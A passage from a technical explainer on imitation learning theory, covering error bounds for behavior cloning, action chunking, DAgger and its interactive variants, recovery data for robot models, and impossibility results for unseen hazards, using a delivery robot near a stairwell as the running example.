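| Demonstrations | Trips with any disagreement, at most | Loss per trip if falls were impossible (R = 1) | Loss per trip with falls (R = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
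| 1,000 | 1.7% | 0.017 deliveries | 17 deliveries |
| 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.0017 | 1.7 |
| 168,000 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| 1,680,000 | 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

The possibility of a fall multiplies every bound by 1,000. With 10,000 demonstrations, the guarantee then allows an average loss larger than the value of the delivery, although an engineer who considers only deliveries would expect to lose almost nothing.

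The column of disagreements is more informative about the open door. With 10,000 demonstrations, the bound allows the learner to disagree with the demonstrator on 0.17% of trips. The door is open on only 0.01%, so a policy that falls at every open door is well within the bound. In general, the bound allows the learner to be wrong every time about an event rarer than ln(|Π|/δ)/N. If no recording contains the event, the logarithmic loss is the same however the policy handles it.

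The guarantee begins to restrict what the policy does at the open door after about 168,000 demonstrations. By then the recordings would contain about 17 open doors, so this bound, like the one on feature counts, becomes useful only once the state is unlikely to be missing from the data.

The bound is more encouraging for states that the demonstrator avoids. A robot at the edge with the door closed must already have acted differently from the demonstrator somewhere along the corridor, so with 10,000 demonstrations it can end up there on at most 0.17% of trips. The bound holds whatever the robot does at the edge, because it already counts every such trip as a total loss.

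The practical difficulty is the size of the policy class. If each setting of a network's million 32-bit parameters counts as a separate policy, ln|Π| is about 22 million, and limiting disagreements to 1 trip in 10,000 would take more than 200 billion demonstrations. This overstates the problem, since most of those settings produce nearly identical behavior. For policies that depend linearly on d features, Foster and colleagues replace ln|Π| with roughly d. They leave open how best to measure the complexity of policy classes in general.

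### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A robot that chooses a steering angle will almost never match the demonstrator's angle exactly. If it is off by even a thousandth of a degree on every step, every trip contains a disagreement. The share ρ of trips with a disagreement is then 100%, and the bound R × ρ rules nothing out.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that this matters even under conditions that seem ideal for imitation. The systems they consider are exponentially stable, both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls them, meaning that the effect of a small disturbance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step. The demonstrator's policy is deterministic and smooth, so its action changes gradually with the state.

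They nevertheless prove that for some systems of this kind, any similarly simple imitator can have an error in operation of at least a constant times

1.05^H × (its unavoidable error on the demonstrator's states)

up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the imitator's actions can vary. For H = 100, the first factor is about 130. "Simple" here means smooth, dependent only on the current state, and free of randomness apart from noise that is the same in every state. The result applies to every method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment.

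The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. In a slightly simplified version, x is the robot's sideways drift, y is another part of its state, and u is its steering action:

system 1: x′ = 1.2x + 0.3y + u, y′ = −0.3x + 0.6y

system 2: x′ = −0.95x + 0.3y + u, y′ = 0.6y

Without steering, both systems are stable. In system 1, the drift would grow by 20% per step on its own, but its interaction with y brings it back. The demonstrator steers with u = −1.2x − 0.3y in system 1 and u = 0.95x − 0.3y in system 2, and each rule cancels the drift in one step.

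The demonstrator never drifts in the recordings, however, so x is always zero and the recorded action is −0.3y in both systems. An imitator must reproduce that action but choose its own response to drift, a, so it steers with u = ax − 0.3y. The term −0.3y cancels the interaction that kept system 1 stable. Each step then multiplies the drift by 1.2 + a in system 1 and by −0.95 + a in system 2. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which makes the drift grow by 7.5% per step in both systems. Over 100 steps, a drift of 1 millimeter becomes 1.4 meters.

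In the full construction, the drift starts in a region where the demonstrator's action is a complicated function of the state, and the learner can only estimate that function. Smoothness matters because a smooth policy is nearly linear for small drifts, so a single number such as *a* describes its response. The imitator could avoid the problem by not copying −0.3y, but it would then imitate poorly in the states the demonstrator visited.

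Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on a system of this type. During training, the error on held-out recordings fell while the error when the policies controlled the system rose. Random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies because the system is stable when left alone. This does not contradict the results for Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, since the theorem proves that such systems exist but does not establish how common they are in practice.

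### Randomness and rare excursions

More complicated policies can avoid the exponential growth in these examples, though one of the ways is poorly suited to a robot near a stairwell. Simchowitz and colleagues describe a one-dimensional system in which each step multiplies the drift by either ρ or −ρ, where ρ is now greater than 1. The learner knows ρ but not the sign. For one of the two signs, a smooth deterministic policy makes the drift grow by a factor of at least ρ per step.

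Instead, the policy can toss a coin at every step to decide whether to correct as if the sign were positive or negative. If it guesses right, the drift disappears for good; otherwise, the drift is multiplied by 2ρ. Simchowitz and colleagues compare this to a gambler who keeps doubling the stake and is certain to go broke eventually, just as the drift is certain to reach zero.

Suppose ρ is 1.1, the drift starts at 1 millimeter and the stairs are 1 meter away. With the less favorable sign, the smooth policy reaches the stairs within 73 steps on every trip. The random policy reaches them only if its random choice is wrong nine times in a row, which happens on 1 trip in 512. Its average error is therefore much lower, particularly if the error measure has a ceiling. But the remaining error consists entirely of rare, large excursions, and if a fall counts as 1,000 lost deliveries, the robot would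 still lose about two deliveries per trip on average.

### Unstable systems and spread-out demonstrations

For a system that is unstable when left alone, like a pole balanced on end, no choice of policy can rule out exponential error growth. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that even when the demonstrator keeps such a system stable, the worst-case error is at least a constant times 2^H × ε, up to a fixed ceiling, where H is the horizon and ε is the achievable error on the demonstrator's states. Ten doublings turn an error of 0.001 into about 1. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings, even if the learned policy is random, abrupt or based on the whole history of the trip. It requires the system to have enough state variables, about 43 for a horizon of 100.

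Plain behavior cloning can still succeed if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. Roughly, the demonstrator's states at each step must have a smooth probability density over some region, with only a small probability η of being outside the region or close to its border. If the policies are also smooth and the demonstrator keeps the system stable, then once the imitation error is small enough, the error in operation is at most a constant times

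H × (imitation error + √η)

The constant depends on the system and the number of state variables. The two-systems argument fails here because some recordings show the robot drifting and the demonstrator correcting it.

A skilled demonstrator who keeps to the center line provides the least spread, and so the least protection. The square root also weakens the guarantee for rare states. If η is 1 in 10,000, then √η is 0.01, which is a hundred times larger, and the other factors then multiply it.

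All these theorems assume that the cost per step is between 0 and 1 and changes gradually with the state. This makes the negative results stronger, because errors can grow exponentially even without large or abrupt costs. It also makes the positive result harder to apply to a staircase, where a centimeter can be the difference between completing a trip normally and a loss of 1,000.

### Why action chunks help

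Most recent robot-learning systems use action chunking, in which the policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and carries out several of them before the next observation. In Simchowitz and colleagues' difficult system, a policy that executed actions in chunks of eight avoided the exponential growth in error.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains this in terms of stability. In the two-systems example, the imitator's own corrections made the drift grow. A robot does not react to drift while it carries out a chunk, so a system that is stable when left alone has time to reduce the drift. Zhang and colleagues prove that with sufficiently long chunks, the error in operation is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrator's states, and the constant does not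 depend on the horizon. The chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability.

In this theory, the robot must execute the chunk, because predicting eight actions and using only the first gives no protection. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Tool Hang, a demanding simulated assembly task, where executing slightly longer chunks drastically improved success and prediction length mattered less.

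Many robot arms have a fast low-level controller that moves the hand to whatever position the policy requests. The arm and controller together meet the condition that the system be stable when left alone. For systems that don't meet it, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise to the demonstrator's actions on some of the recorded runs, while recording the action the demonstrator intended. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, so the recordings show how the demonstrator gets back. This covers states near the demonstrator's usual path, but covering the edge of the stairs would require noise strong enough to put the robot there.

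Their guarantee limits the total squared deviation from the demonstrator's trip, averaged over trips. Each step adds at most 1 to the total, so that rare runaway trips do not dominate the average. If the average is 0.01 and the stairs are one unit from the demonstrator's path, the robot could still reach them on 1% of trips. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1 trip in 100,000 would require an average of 0.00001.

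### Delayed policies

Stability may not be the main reason chunking works in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares action chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. If chunking helped because the robot commits to a sequence of actions or makes fewer decisions, a delayed policy should not share the benefit.

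In theory it does. Lazzati and colleagues consider systems in which errors need not shrink by themselves, and construct one where a policy that uses the current observation has an error proportional to 2^H. For chunks of k actions and for a delay of k steps, they prove the same upper bound, proportional to

(k + 1)^(H/k)

An earlier observation is more like the demonstrator's because the robot has had less time to stray. With H = 100 and k = 10, the bound falls from about 10^30 times the imitation error to about 26 billion times, which is still loose.

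The experiments used human demonstrations of simulated robot-arm tasks, including the 90 tasks in Libero-90 and four from the Robomimic benchmark. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Current observation, one action | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
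| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay did better than chunking on Libero-90, but achieved only part of chunking's gain on the Robomimic tasks and on three tasks with a real robot arm. A policy that picked a random delay at each step came close to chunking in simulation and matched or exceeded it on the real arm. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking policy acts like an ensemble because it learns to predict each action from several earlier observations. Combining several separately trained networks worked better still, raising success on Transport to 41.5%.

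Part of the benefit of chunking comes from handling pauses in the demonstrations, which is a separate problem from compounding errors. People opening a drawer tend to pause once they have hold of the handle. A policy that sees only the current image can't tell how long it has been waiting, so it can only wait or move with some probability at each step. A delayed policy can reproduce the pause. But chunking also helped in tasks where the demonstrators showed little pausing or similar behavior, so pauses don't explain all of the benefit. The results also depend on how often the robot acts. Most experiments used 15 to 20 actions per second, and at 50 to 60, delayed policies no longer matched chunking.

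A success rate counts all failures equally, whether the arm misses the carrot or breaks something. The real-robot tests used 50 runs of each policy on each task. By the rule of three, even 50 flawless runs would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

Chunks and delays also have a drawback that such tests are unlikely to reveal. A delivery robot that commits to ten steps at a time will usually have chosen what to do at the edge of the stairs before it could see that the door was open. A robot that acts on an observation from ten steps earlier has the same problem. The drawback makes no difference on the 9,999 trips out of 10,000 when the door is closed, and on those trips either robot may well steer better than one that reacts to every new observation.

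## Interactive correction during training

If the demonstrator is still available during training, the engineer can run a cloned policy, see which states its errors lead to, and ask the demonstrator what to do in them. The standard algorithm for this is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. Most later methods for correcting a policy during training build on it.

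### How DAgger works

DAgger starts with an empty data set and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for one or more trips. In the first round, the demonstrator usually drives instead.
2. Have the demonstrator label every state on those trips with the action they would have taken.
3. Add the labeled states to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the combined data by ordinary supervised learning.

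After the last round, the engineer tests the policies from all the rounds and keeps the best one.

The robot's own action determines where it goes next, but only the demonstrator's action becomes training data. If the robot steers right toward the stairs where the demonstrator would have steered left, the data set records "left" and the robot still goes right. The demonstrator also labels the next state the robot reaches, so the data come to include examples of how to recover from the robot's typical mistakes.

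The first few policies can be so poor that they visit states no later policy will reach. The engineer may therefore let the demonstrator control a random share of the steps, as long as that share falls toward zero over the rounds, because even a small share changes which states the robot reaches. If the demonstrator controls a random 1% of steps, the learner controls every step in only 37% of 100-step trips. Ross and colleagues found that giving the learner full control after the first round often works best.

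### The guarantee and its proof

Let ε now be the fraction of steps on which the learner disagrees with the demonstrator when the learner is driving. As before, u is the largest extra cost of one wrong action if the demonstrator takes over afterward. Ross and colleagues prove that

cost(π_L) ≤ cost(π_D) + uHε

The proof replaces the learner with the demonstrator one step at a time. It considers trips on which the learner controls the first t steps and the demonstrator controls the rest. The demonstrator drives the whole trip when t = 0, and the learner does when t = H.

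Now compare a handover after step 36 with a handover after step 37. The learner drives the first 36 steps in both cases, so the robot is equally likely to be in any given state when step 37 begins. The demonstrator drives from step 38 onward in both cases. The only difference is who chooses the action at step 37. If the two would choose the same action, the expected costs are equal. If they would choose differently, the learner's choice adds at most u. Moving the handover one step later therefore adds at most

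u × (chance that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator at step 37)

Going from t = 0 to t = H takes H such moves. The chances of disagreement add up to Hε, so the total extra cost is at most uHε.

The handovers to the demonstrator are hypothetical and appear only in the proof. They make it possible to count the loss from each mistake separately, whereas the quadratic bound for behavior cloning is derived by assuming the worst possible outcome after the first mistake.

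The remaining step is to show that DAgger finds a policy with a small ε on its own trips. Each round tests a policy on states that were not available when it was trained. DAgger then retrains on all the data so far, which is a well-studied strategy for such repeated prediction problems. For certain strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, the strategy's average error over many rounds approaches the error of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so its error on its own trips is close to that best value.

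Neural networks do not have convex losses, so this part of the proof does not strictly cover them. Even the best policy in hindsight may also have a large loss if no policy in the family can reproduce the demonstrator's actions on the combined data.

### The kart and Mario experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated steering around a track floating in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. The learner was a linear controller that received a 25-by-19-pixel image. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all much alike and showed few recoveries. DAgger added one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images, per round. Its policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe, an earlier interactive method that chooses at random among several policies, still fell about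 twice per lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could simulate the exact consequences of each move. Stages averaged about 4,250 units in length, and DAgger's policy covered 2,980 before it died, finished or ran out of time. Letting the planner control half the steps in the second round, a quarter in the third and so on raised this to 3,030. The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never included getting unstuck. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the planner then labeled those situations.

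Mistakes in these games had minor consequences. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the center, so training with DAgger could continue after any number of falls.

### One irreversible mistake sets the bound

DAgger's guarantee is only better than the quadratic bound if mistakes are cheap to correct. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001:

| Largest extra cost of one wrong action, u | Extra cost per trip allowed by uHε |
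|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 (a fall down the stairs) | 100 |

If each step costs at most 1, u is at most 100, and at that value the bound equals the quadratic bound for behavior cloning, H²ε = 10. If the demonstrator can always recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the trip is. For the delivery robot, u is the full cost of a fall, so the guarantee is no better than the general bound for behavior cloning, RHε.

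Because u is a maximum, a single dangerous state can determine it. Foster and colleagues take the maximum over all states, while Ross and colleagues include only states that the learner has some chance of reaching. If a policy never strays to the edge while the door is closed, the second definition leaves that state out of the maximum. But the open door forces every policy to the edge, so u is 1,000 under either definition.

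The proof also supports a more precise calculation, in which each mistake counts at its own cost. Suppose the robot makes a harmless steering error on one step in 1,000 and a fatal error at the open door on one step in a million. Its expected loss is then

100 × (0.001 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1,000) = 0.1 deliveries per trip

The fatal errors account for the entire loss but only about a thousandth of the disagreements, so an engineer watching ε fall from round to round probably couldn't tell from it whether they had disappeared.

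### Which missing states DAgger reaches

DAgger is well suited to states that demonstrators avoid. Its rounds show where the learner goes, as test runs do, and whenever the learner reaches the edge with the door closed, the expert also labels that state with the correct action.

DAgger has no such advantage with rare states that do not depend on the driver, so the engineer still needs about 30,000 trips to be reasonably sure of seeing the door open. It also does not produce a label for the wet landing unless someone happens to mop the landing during training.

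Even for avoided states, the robot has to go to the edge of the stairs before the demonstrator can label what it does there. Suppose an early policy reaches the edge on 1 trip in 50 and falls on half of those visits. A round of 1,000 trips would then produce 20 visits and 10 falls, a loss of 10,000 deliveries. The demonstrator can label the recorded images afterward, so even a visit that ends in a fall provides training data, but the owner still loses the robot.

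*ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lists this safety problem and the need for constant input from a teacher as DAgger's two main drawbacks. Training in a simulator avoids the damage, but it helps only if the simulator includes the hazard.

### Who decides when to correct

Several variants of DAgger reduce its danger or the labor it requires. They differ in what triggers a correction and in what can go wrong while the robot is learning.

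| Method | What triggers a correction | What can go wrong during training |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Every state gets a label | The learner carries out its own mistakes |
| HG-DAgger | A supervisor sees danger | The supervisor reacts too late |
| Uncertainty-gated methods | The policy's uncertainty passes a threshold | The policy is wrong but confident |
| DART | Random noise disturbs the demonstrator | The noise pushes the robot into a hazard |
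| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | A supervisor sees danger, and software adds variations | The supervisor reacts too late, or the software's route back is unsafe |

**Human takeover.** *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) points out that rapid switching between a person and a policy can make a robot oscillate, which makes it hard for the person to correct the robot. In HG-DAgger, a human-gated version of DAgger from 2019, a supervisor watches the robot, takes full control when it enters an unsafe state, drives it to safety and hands control back. The supervisor's actions during the takeover become new training data.

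A supervisor who always intervenes two steps before the edge can keep the robot off the stairs during training, but provides many examples of turning back and none of what to do at the edge. Those examples may be enough when the door is closed. On the one trip in 10,000 when the door is open, the robot cannot turn back, so the supervisor must still be paying attention and drive it past the stairs.

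Human takeovers also make DAgger's theorem harder to apply. Wang and Kantor note that the data match the policy's own states less closely if the person decides when to return control. The theorem depends on the learner's error rate on its own trips, which is then harder to determine.

Human takeover is common in current robotics. In *DeMaVLA*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used it to train a two-armed robot that folds shirts, skirts, pants and towels. The robot succeeded on 92.5% of trials, compared with 76.3% for an earlier model fine-tuned on the folding tasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections, because the new model also had a different design and about 5,000 hours of earlier training data. A failure meant only that the robot took more than five minutes or the garment fell off the table.

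With uncertainty-gated methods, the supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly. The robot estimates its uncertainty, for example from the disagreement among several separately trained networks, and requests help when the estimate is high. It can keep requesting help after deployment, but during training each response also improves the policy.

In Luijkx and colleagues' method, the robot shows the teacher its planned action when it asks for feedback. The teacher can approve the plan, point out a different goal that the plan would achieve, or demonstrate a better action. All three responses provide training data. The method is designed for robots that choose among ready-made skills such as grasping or pushing, because a teacher could not review a plan several times a second.

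The software adjusts the uncertainty threshold to maintain a target chosen by the user. One option is sensitivity, the share of the robot's failures that it would have asked about beforehand. Sensitivity counts a dropped parcel and a fall equally, so if fewer than one failure in ten happens at an open door, the robot could fail to ask at every open door and still meet a 90% target. The approach also relies on the policy being uncertain when it is about to fail, but the policy may be no more uncertain at the first open door than in an ordinary stretch of corridor.

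**Noise in the demonstrations.** DART, from 2017, uses the kind of noise injection that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The demonstrator keeps control throughout, and, as Wang and Kantor describe it, the software shapes the noise to resemble the learner's errors. If a_L is the learner's action and a_D the demonstrator's, the noise has a covariance proportional to the average of

(a_L − a_D)(a_L − a_D)ᵀ

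The error covariance matrix records how large the errors are in each direction and which errors tend to occur together, so a robot that errs mostly sideways gets mostly sideways noise. The engineer also has to guess how large the finished policy's errors will be. If the guess is poor, the engineer may have to repeat the process with a demonstrator who is annoyed and struggling with the controls.

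Wang and Kantor's method adds noise in software instead of during the demonstration. People first provide corrections by taking over from the policy. Software then estimates the policy's typical error from the spread of its predicted actions and from simulated runs, creates shifted copies of the recorded states, and labels each copy with a smooth path back to the recorded trajectory.

They tested it on a simulated three-link arm that had to reach around obstacles, with a planning program in place of the human supervisor. Behavior cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of HG-DAgger raised this to 87.3%, and adding the calibrated noise to the same corrections raised it to 89.3%. On average across the five rounds, the noise added 2.8 percentage points, about as much as the best of several fixed noise levels they tried.

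The gain was larger in a photorealistic simulation of an arm reaching for an engine lever. Success was 58.0% with behavior cloning, 57.4% after one round of HG-DAgger and 68.8% with calibrated noise, though the standard errors of the last two were 4 to 6 points. Success with noise was 63.4% after a second round. HG-DAgger helped little because most failures were collisions in the first second, which left few opportunities to intervene.

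The noise matches typical errors, so it rarely pushes the robot as far as distant hazards. In the three-link task, the best fixed noise level was 8 to 16 typical steps in the first round and 2 to 4 by the fourth, and large amounts of noise hurt the later policies. If the stairs are five standard deviations from the robot's path, normally distributed noise will reach them about three times in 10 million samples. The labels there are also less trustworthy, because they come from a rule for returning to the path, not from a person who knows what is safe on a stair edge.

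Takeovers also have to last long enough to be useful for training. Wang and Kantor's policy predicts actions in chunks, and they discard corrections shorter than one chunk. A supervisor who grabs the controls for a fraction of a second at the top of the stairs may save the robot without adding anything to its training data.

### When querying beats behavior cloning

Foster and colleagues' log-loss analysis removed much of DAgger's theoretical advantage, and they proved a worst-case limit that holds even for a learner that can query the demonstrator. Their comparison counts labeled trips, whereas Li and Zhang (2024) count labeled states in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning: Provably Beating Behavior Cloning*. A person can often answer a question about one moment without annotating the whole trip.

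Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one state from the trip at random, asks for the demonstrator's action there and updates the policy. Under the same assumptions as the log-loss bound, after n labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_D) − J(π_L) ≤ uH × (ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n

For behavior cloning with n recorded steps, the corresponding bound is proportional to RH × ln|Π| / n, where R is the range of possible returns. Querying therefore has the better guarantee if a label from a live query costs less than about R/u times as much as a recorded one.

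When returns vary widely but a single mistake does little harm, R/u is large and querying is worthwhile. For the delivery robot, R and u are both 1,000 because one wrong action can lose everything. The ratio is therefore 1, and the theory gives no reason to prefer queries even at the same price. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, 100,000 queries give a bound of about 20 deliveries per trip. The simple log-loss bound was 17 for 1,000 demonstrations, which contain the same number of labeled steps.

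The experiments were more favorable to querying. On several of four simulated walking and running tasks, STAGGER matched or beat behavior cloning while using half as many labels. The benefit was smaller on the easier tasks.

### A cliff, a slope and a rest area

Li and Zhang also combine the two kinds of data. Their hybrid algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, first rules out every policy that contradicts the recorded demonstrations, then queries the expert to choose among the rest. Its general guarantee is roughly as good as that of the better of the two methods alone. They construct a problem with four kinds of state to show that the hybrid can do much better than either.

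| State | The demonstrator's action leads to | Any other action leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff path | The cliff path, or occasionally the slope | Death |
| Slope | The cliff path | The rest area |
| Rest area | The cliff path | The rest area again |
| Death | No way out | No way out |

The demonstrator never enters the rest area and never dies. The slope has a very large number of states, and the demonstrator rarely visits any given one. In a state without a label, the learner picks at random among so many actions that it is nearly always wrong.

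Suppose a trip has 100 steps, the cliff path has 200 states and the slope has 32,000. The demonstrator spends an average of eight steps per trip on the slope, so any particular slope state appears about once in 4,000 trips. Li and Zhang's proof then gives these results:

- With fewer than 200 demonstrations, behavior cloning has at least a 50% chance of losing half the demonstrator's return or more. It reaches an unfamiliar slope state, makes a mistake and stays in the rest area, for which it has no label.
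- With up to about 1,660 queries and no demonstrations, STAGGER has at least a 50% chance of doing equally badly. It usually dies at the first unfamiliar cliff state, so it learns the path very slowly.
- With 17 demonstrations and at most three queries, the hybrid has at least a 50% chance of matching the demonstrator exactly.

The 17 demonstrations are enough to cover the cliff path, so the learner survives until a mistake on the slope sends it to the rest area for most of the trip. A randomly timed question will probably come while it is there, and one answer teaches it the way out, after which a mistake on the slope does no harm.

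Li and Zhang's simulation of a similar problem, with 1,000 slope states, showed the same pattern. Behavior cloning did poorly even when its demonstrations covered 80% of the slope, because they still contained no example of leaving the rest area.

The demonstrator avoids the rest area, and a single query there helps the learner more than thousands of demonstrations. This result depends on the fatal states being on the cliff path, where the demonstrator spends 92% of the time, while mistakes in the rarely visited slope states are not fatal. The open door is the reverse case, a rare state where a mistake is fatal. If mistakes on the slope were fatal too, the hybrid learner would usually die on its first visit to an unfamiliar part of it, and a label in the rest area would not help.

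Li and Zhang's theory also counts only the labels used in training. It leaves out the runs of the policy and any robots they wreck, although nearly all of STAGGER's early runs end in death. Li and Zhang leave accounting for those runs to future work.

### Recovery data for large robot models

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Engineers typically fine-tune them on successful demonstrations, which seldom show how to recover from a mistake. Two studies from 2026 measured the benefit of recovery data.

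In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused failures and recorded how to fix them. In simulation, they held the robot's gripper open for about a second just as it tried to grasp an object. Averaged over ten tasks, a model trained only on successes completed the task about 15% of the time. Their model completed it 37% of the time in fixed scenes and 43% in randomized ones.

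In tests on a real two-armed robot, a person moved objects, blocked the arms or forced a grip to slip. Adding 50 recovery recordings per task raised average success under these disturbances from 20% to 30% across four tasks. Four times as much recovery data, tested only on pouring water and folding a towel, raised average success on those two tasks from 20% to 75%. These averages are imprecise because each task had about ten trials, but the 55-point increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

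Adding recovery recordings to the training data can make a policy worse. In towel folding without disturbances, a model trained on successful demonstrations worked 40% of the time. Adding complete recovery episodes, including the mistakes that preceded each correction, reduced this to zero because the model also learned to imitate the mistakes. DAgger avoids this because it labels every state with the demonstrator's action, never the robot's own.

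Liufu and colleagues' first remedy is to cut off the part of the recording before the correction begins. They then train on full episodes again, but give each step a progress score: 0 for actions that lead into trouble, 1 for corrections, and intermediate values for the useful early parts of failed attempts. When the robot operates, its input score is always 1, so that it acts as in the good examples. With four times the recovery data, the success rate for towel folding was 70% with scores and 20% without them.

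The study did not measure rare or irreversible failures. The researchers caused a disturbance in every recovery trial, so the results don't show how the robot would handle one that occurs only once in 10,000 trips. They also chose disturbances that rarely make the task impossible. A robot can retry a missed grasp but may get only one attempt to recover at the edge of the stairs.

In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) tried to get more from each correction. A person takes over when the robot is about to fail, fixes the problem and describes it in words, such as "avoid colliding with the steam handle". A vision-language model, which processes images and text, then writes a small program that detects when the correction applies and scores how badly a movement violates it. The software checks that, on the recording, the program scores the robot's behavior just before the takeover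 as worse than the person's correction. In operation, the original robot model proposes several movements and the software picks the one with the best predicted score.

Bahety and colleagues' method worked with very few corrections. On a simulated coffee-mug task, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while fine-tuning the model on HG-DAgger-style takeovers reached only 28% with at least as many. Across three simulated tasks, fine-tuning helped when the robot started from exactly the situation in which the person had corrected it, but not when the objects or the room changed. In real-world tests with three to six corrections per task, their method completed an average of 61.0% of a task's stages, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

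One of their tests comes closer to the problem of a rare hazard. They taught the system to avoid the steam handle from a single correction, then drove the robot toward the handle in ten new scenes. The system detected the danger and prevented the collision all ten times. This is encouraging, since there may be only one example of a rare hazard to learn from. But ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and the researchers again produced the dangerous situation themselves. The test measured whether the system could prevent a collision it had been taught to avoid, but it didn't measure how often other collisions would occur.

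A correction like this could help the delivery robot when the door is closed. If a supervisor once stopped it near the stairs and explained why, the resulting program might keep it away from the edge throughout the building. But when the door is open, the robot has to pass along the edge, so the same rule would penalize every movement that completes the delivery. The software can only choose among the movements the original model proposes, and Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee a recovery if none of them works.

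## What an offline bound can say without extra assumptions

An offline bound is a guarantee computed from fixed data. An engineer has to rely on one when they have only the recordings and can't question the demonstrator or watch the robot drive. If no recorded trip reaches the edge of the stairs, the bound can't show that the robot will act safely there unless the engineer also assumes something about the edge. The proof is short and shows how much loss no learning method can avoid.

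### Two buildings with the same recordings

Suppose the robot can turn either left or right at the edge when the door is open. In building A, left is safe and right leads down the stairs. In building B, right is safe and left leads down the stairs. The argument has four premises:

1. The recordings contain no visit to the edge with the door open.
2. The buildings are otherwise identical, and the demonstrator drives the same way in both everywhere else.
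3. The learner has no other information about which building it is in.
4. No action at the edge is safe in both buildings.

Because the buildings differ only in a state that never came up in the recordings, any such set of recordings is equally probable in A and in B. A learning method turns recordings into a policy, possibly using random numbers, so it produces the same policies with the same probabilities in both buildings. Let q be the probability that the trained robot turns left at the edge. It falls there with probability 1 − q in building A and q in building B. The two probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one building, a robot that reaches the edge falls with probability at least 1/2.

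A better algorithm or more recordings of the corridor can change q but not the sum. Telling the learner how often the door opens, how harmful a fall is and that one of the two turns is fatal doesn't help either, because none of this shows which turn is fatal. With ten possible actions and ten buildings, each with a different single safe action, the same reasoning gives an average error of at least 90%.

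The fourth premise is needed because, if the robot could stop at the edge without harm, a learner could be safe in both buildings without knowing which one it was in.

### The same argument in domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the study of predictors that are trained on one distribution of examples, the source, and used on another, the target. A typical case is a spam filter trained on office email and used to sort personal email. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves the equivalent result for this setting. If some set of inputs has probability zero in the source but not in the target, and nothing constrains the correct labels there, two target problems can fit the source data equally well but require opposite answers on those inputs. No method that uses only source data can guarantee a low error on both problems.

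Unlabeled examples from the target don't solve the problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) gave the learner any number of labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples, and assumed that the correct labeling rule is the same in both domains and that some predictor does well in both. Even so, as Redko, Morvant and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (2020), there are source and target distributions for which every learner has, under some labeling rule, an error of at least one half with probability at least one half. The learner can't tell which predictor is the good one. Similarly, a thousand photographs of the open door would show the robot what the edge looks like, but not which way to turn.

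The standard bound in this field, which Zhao presents, has three terms:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × (distance between the domains) + (error of the best shared predictor)

The distance depends on how much the rate at which two predictors disagree can differ between the two domains. Suppose the source contains only closed doors, and the target differs only in that the robot is at an open door on one step in a million. Half the distance is then at most one in a million, which is just enough to allow for a policy that is wrong at every open door. So the bound is valid, but it does not restrict what the robot does at open doors.

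Engineers often try to correct for a difference between domains by giving more weight to examples that are common in the target. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), this requires the source to give every target input some minimum probability, so it can't help with an open door that never appears in the demonstrations. Ben David and colleagues found pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data where reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

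### The loss that no learner can avoid

The open door will appear in the recordings eventually, so the first premise holds only some of the time. If the door opens with probability p per trip, all N recordings miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The next trip then meets it with probability p, and in one of the two buildings the robot falls at least half the time. Averaged over the data sets the engineer might have collected, the loss in at least one building is therefore at least

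p × (1 − p)^N × C/2

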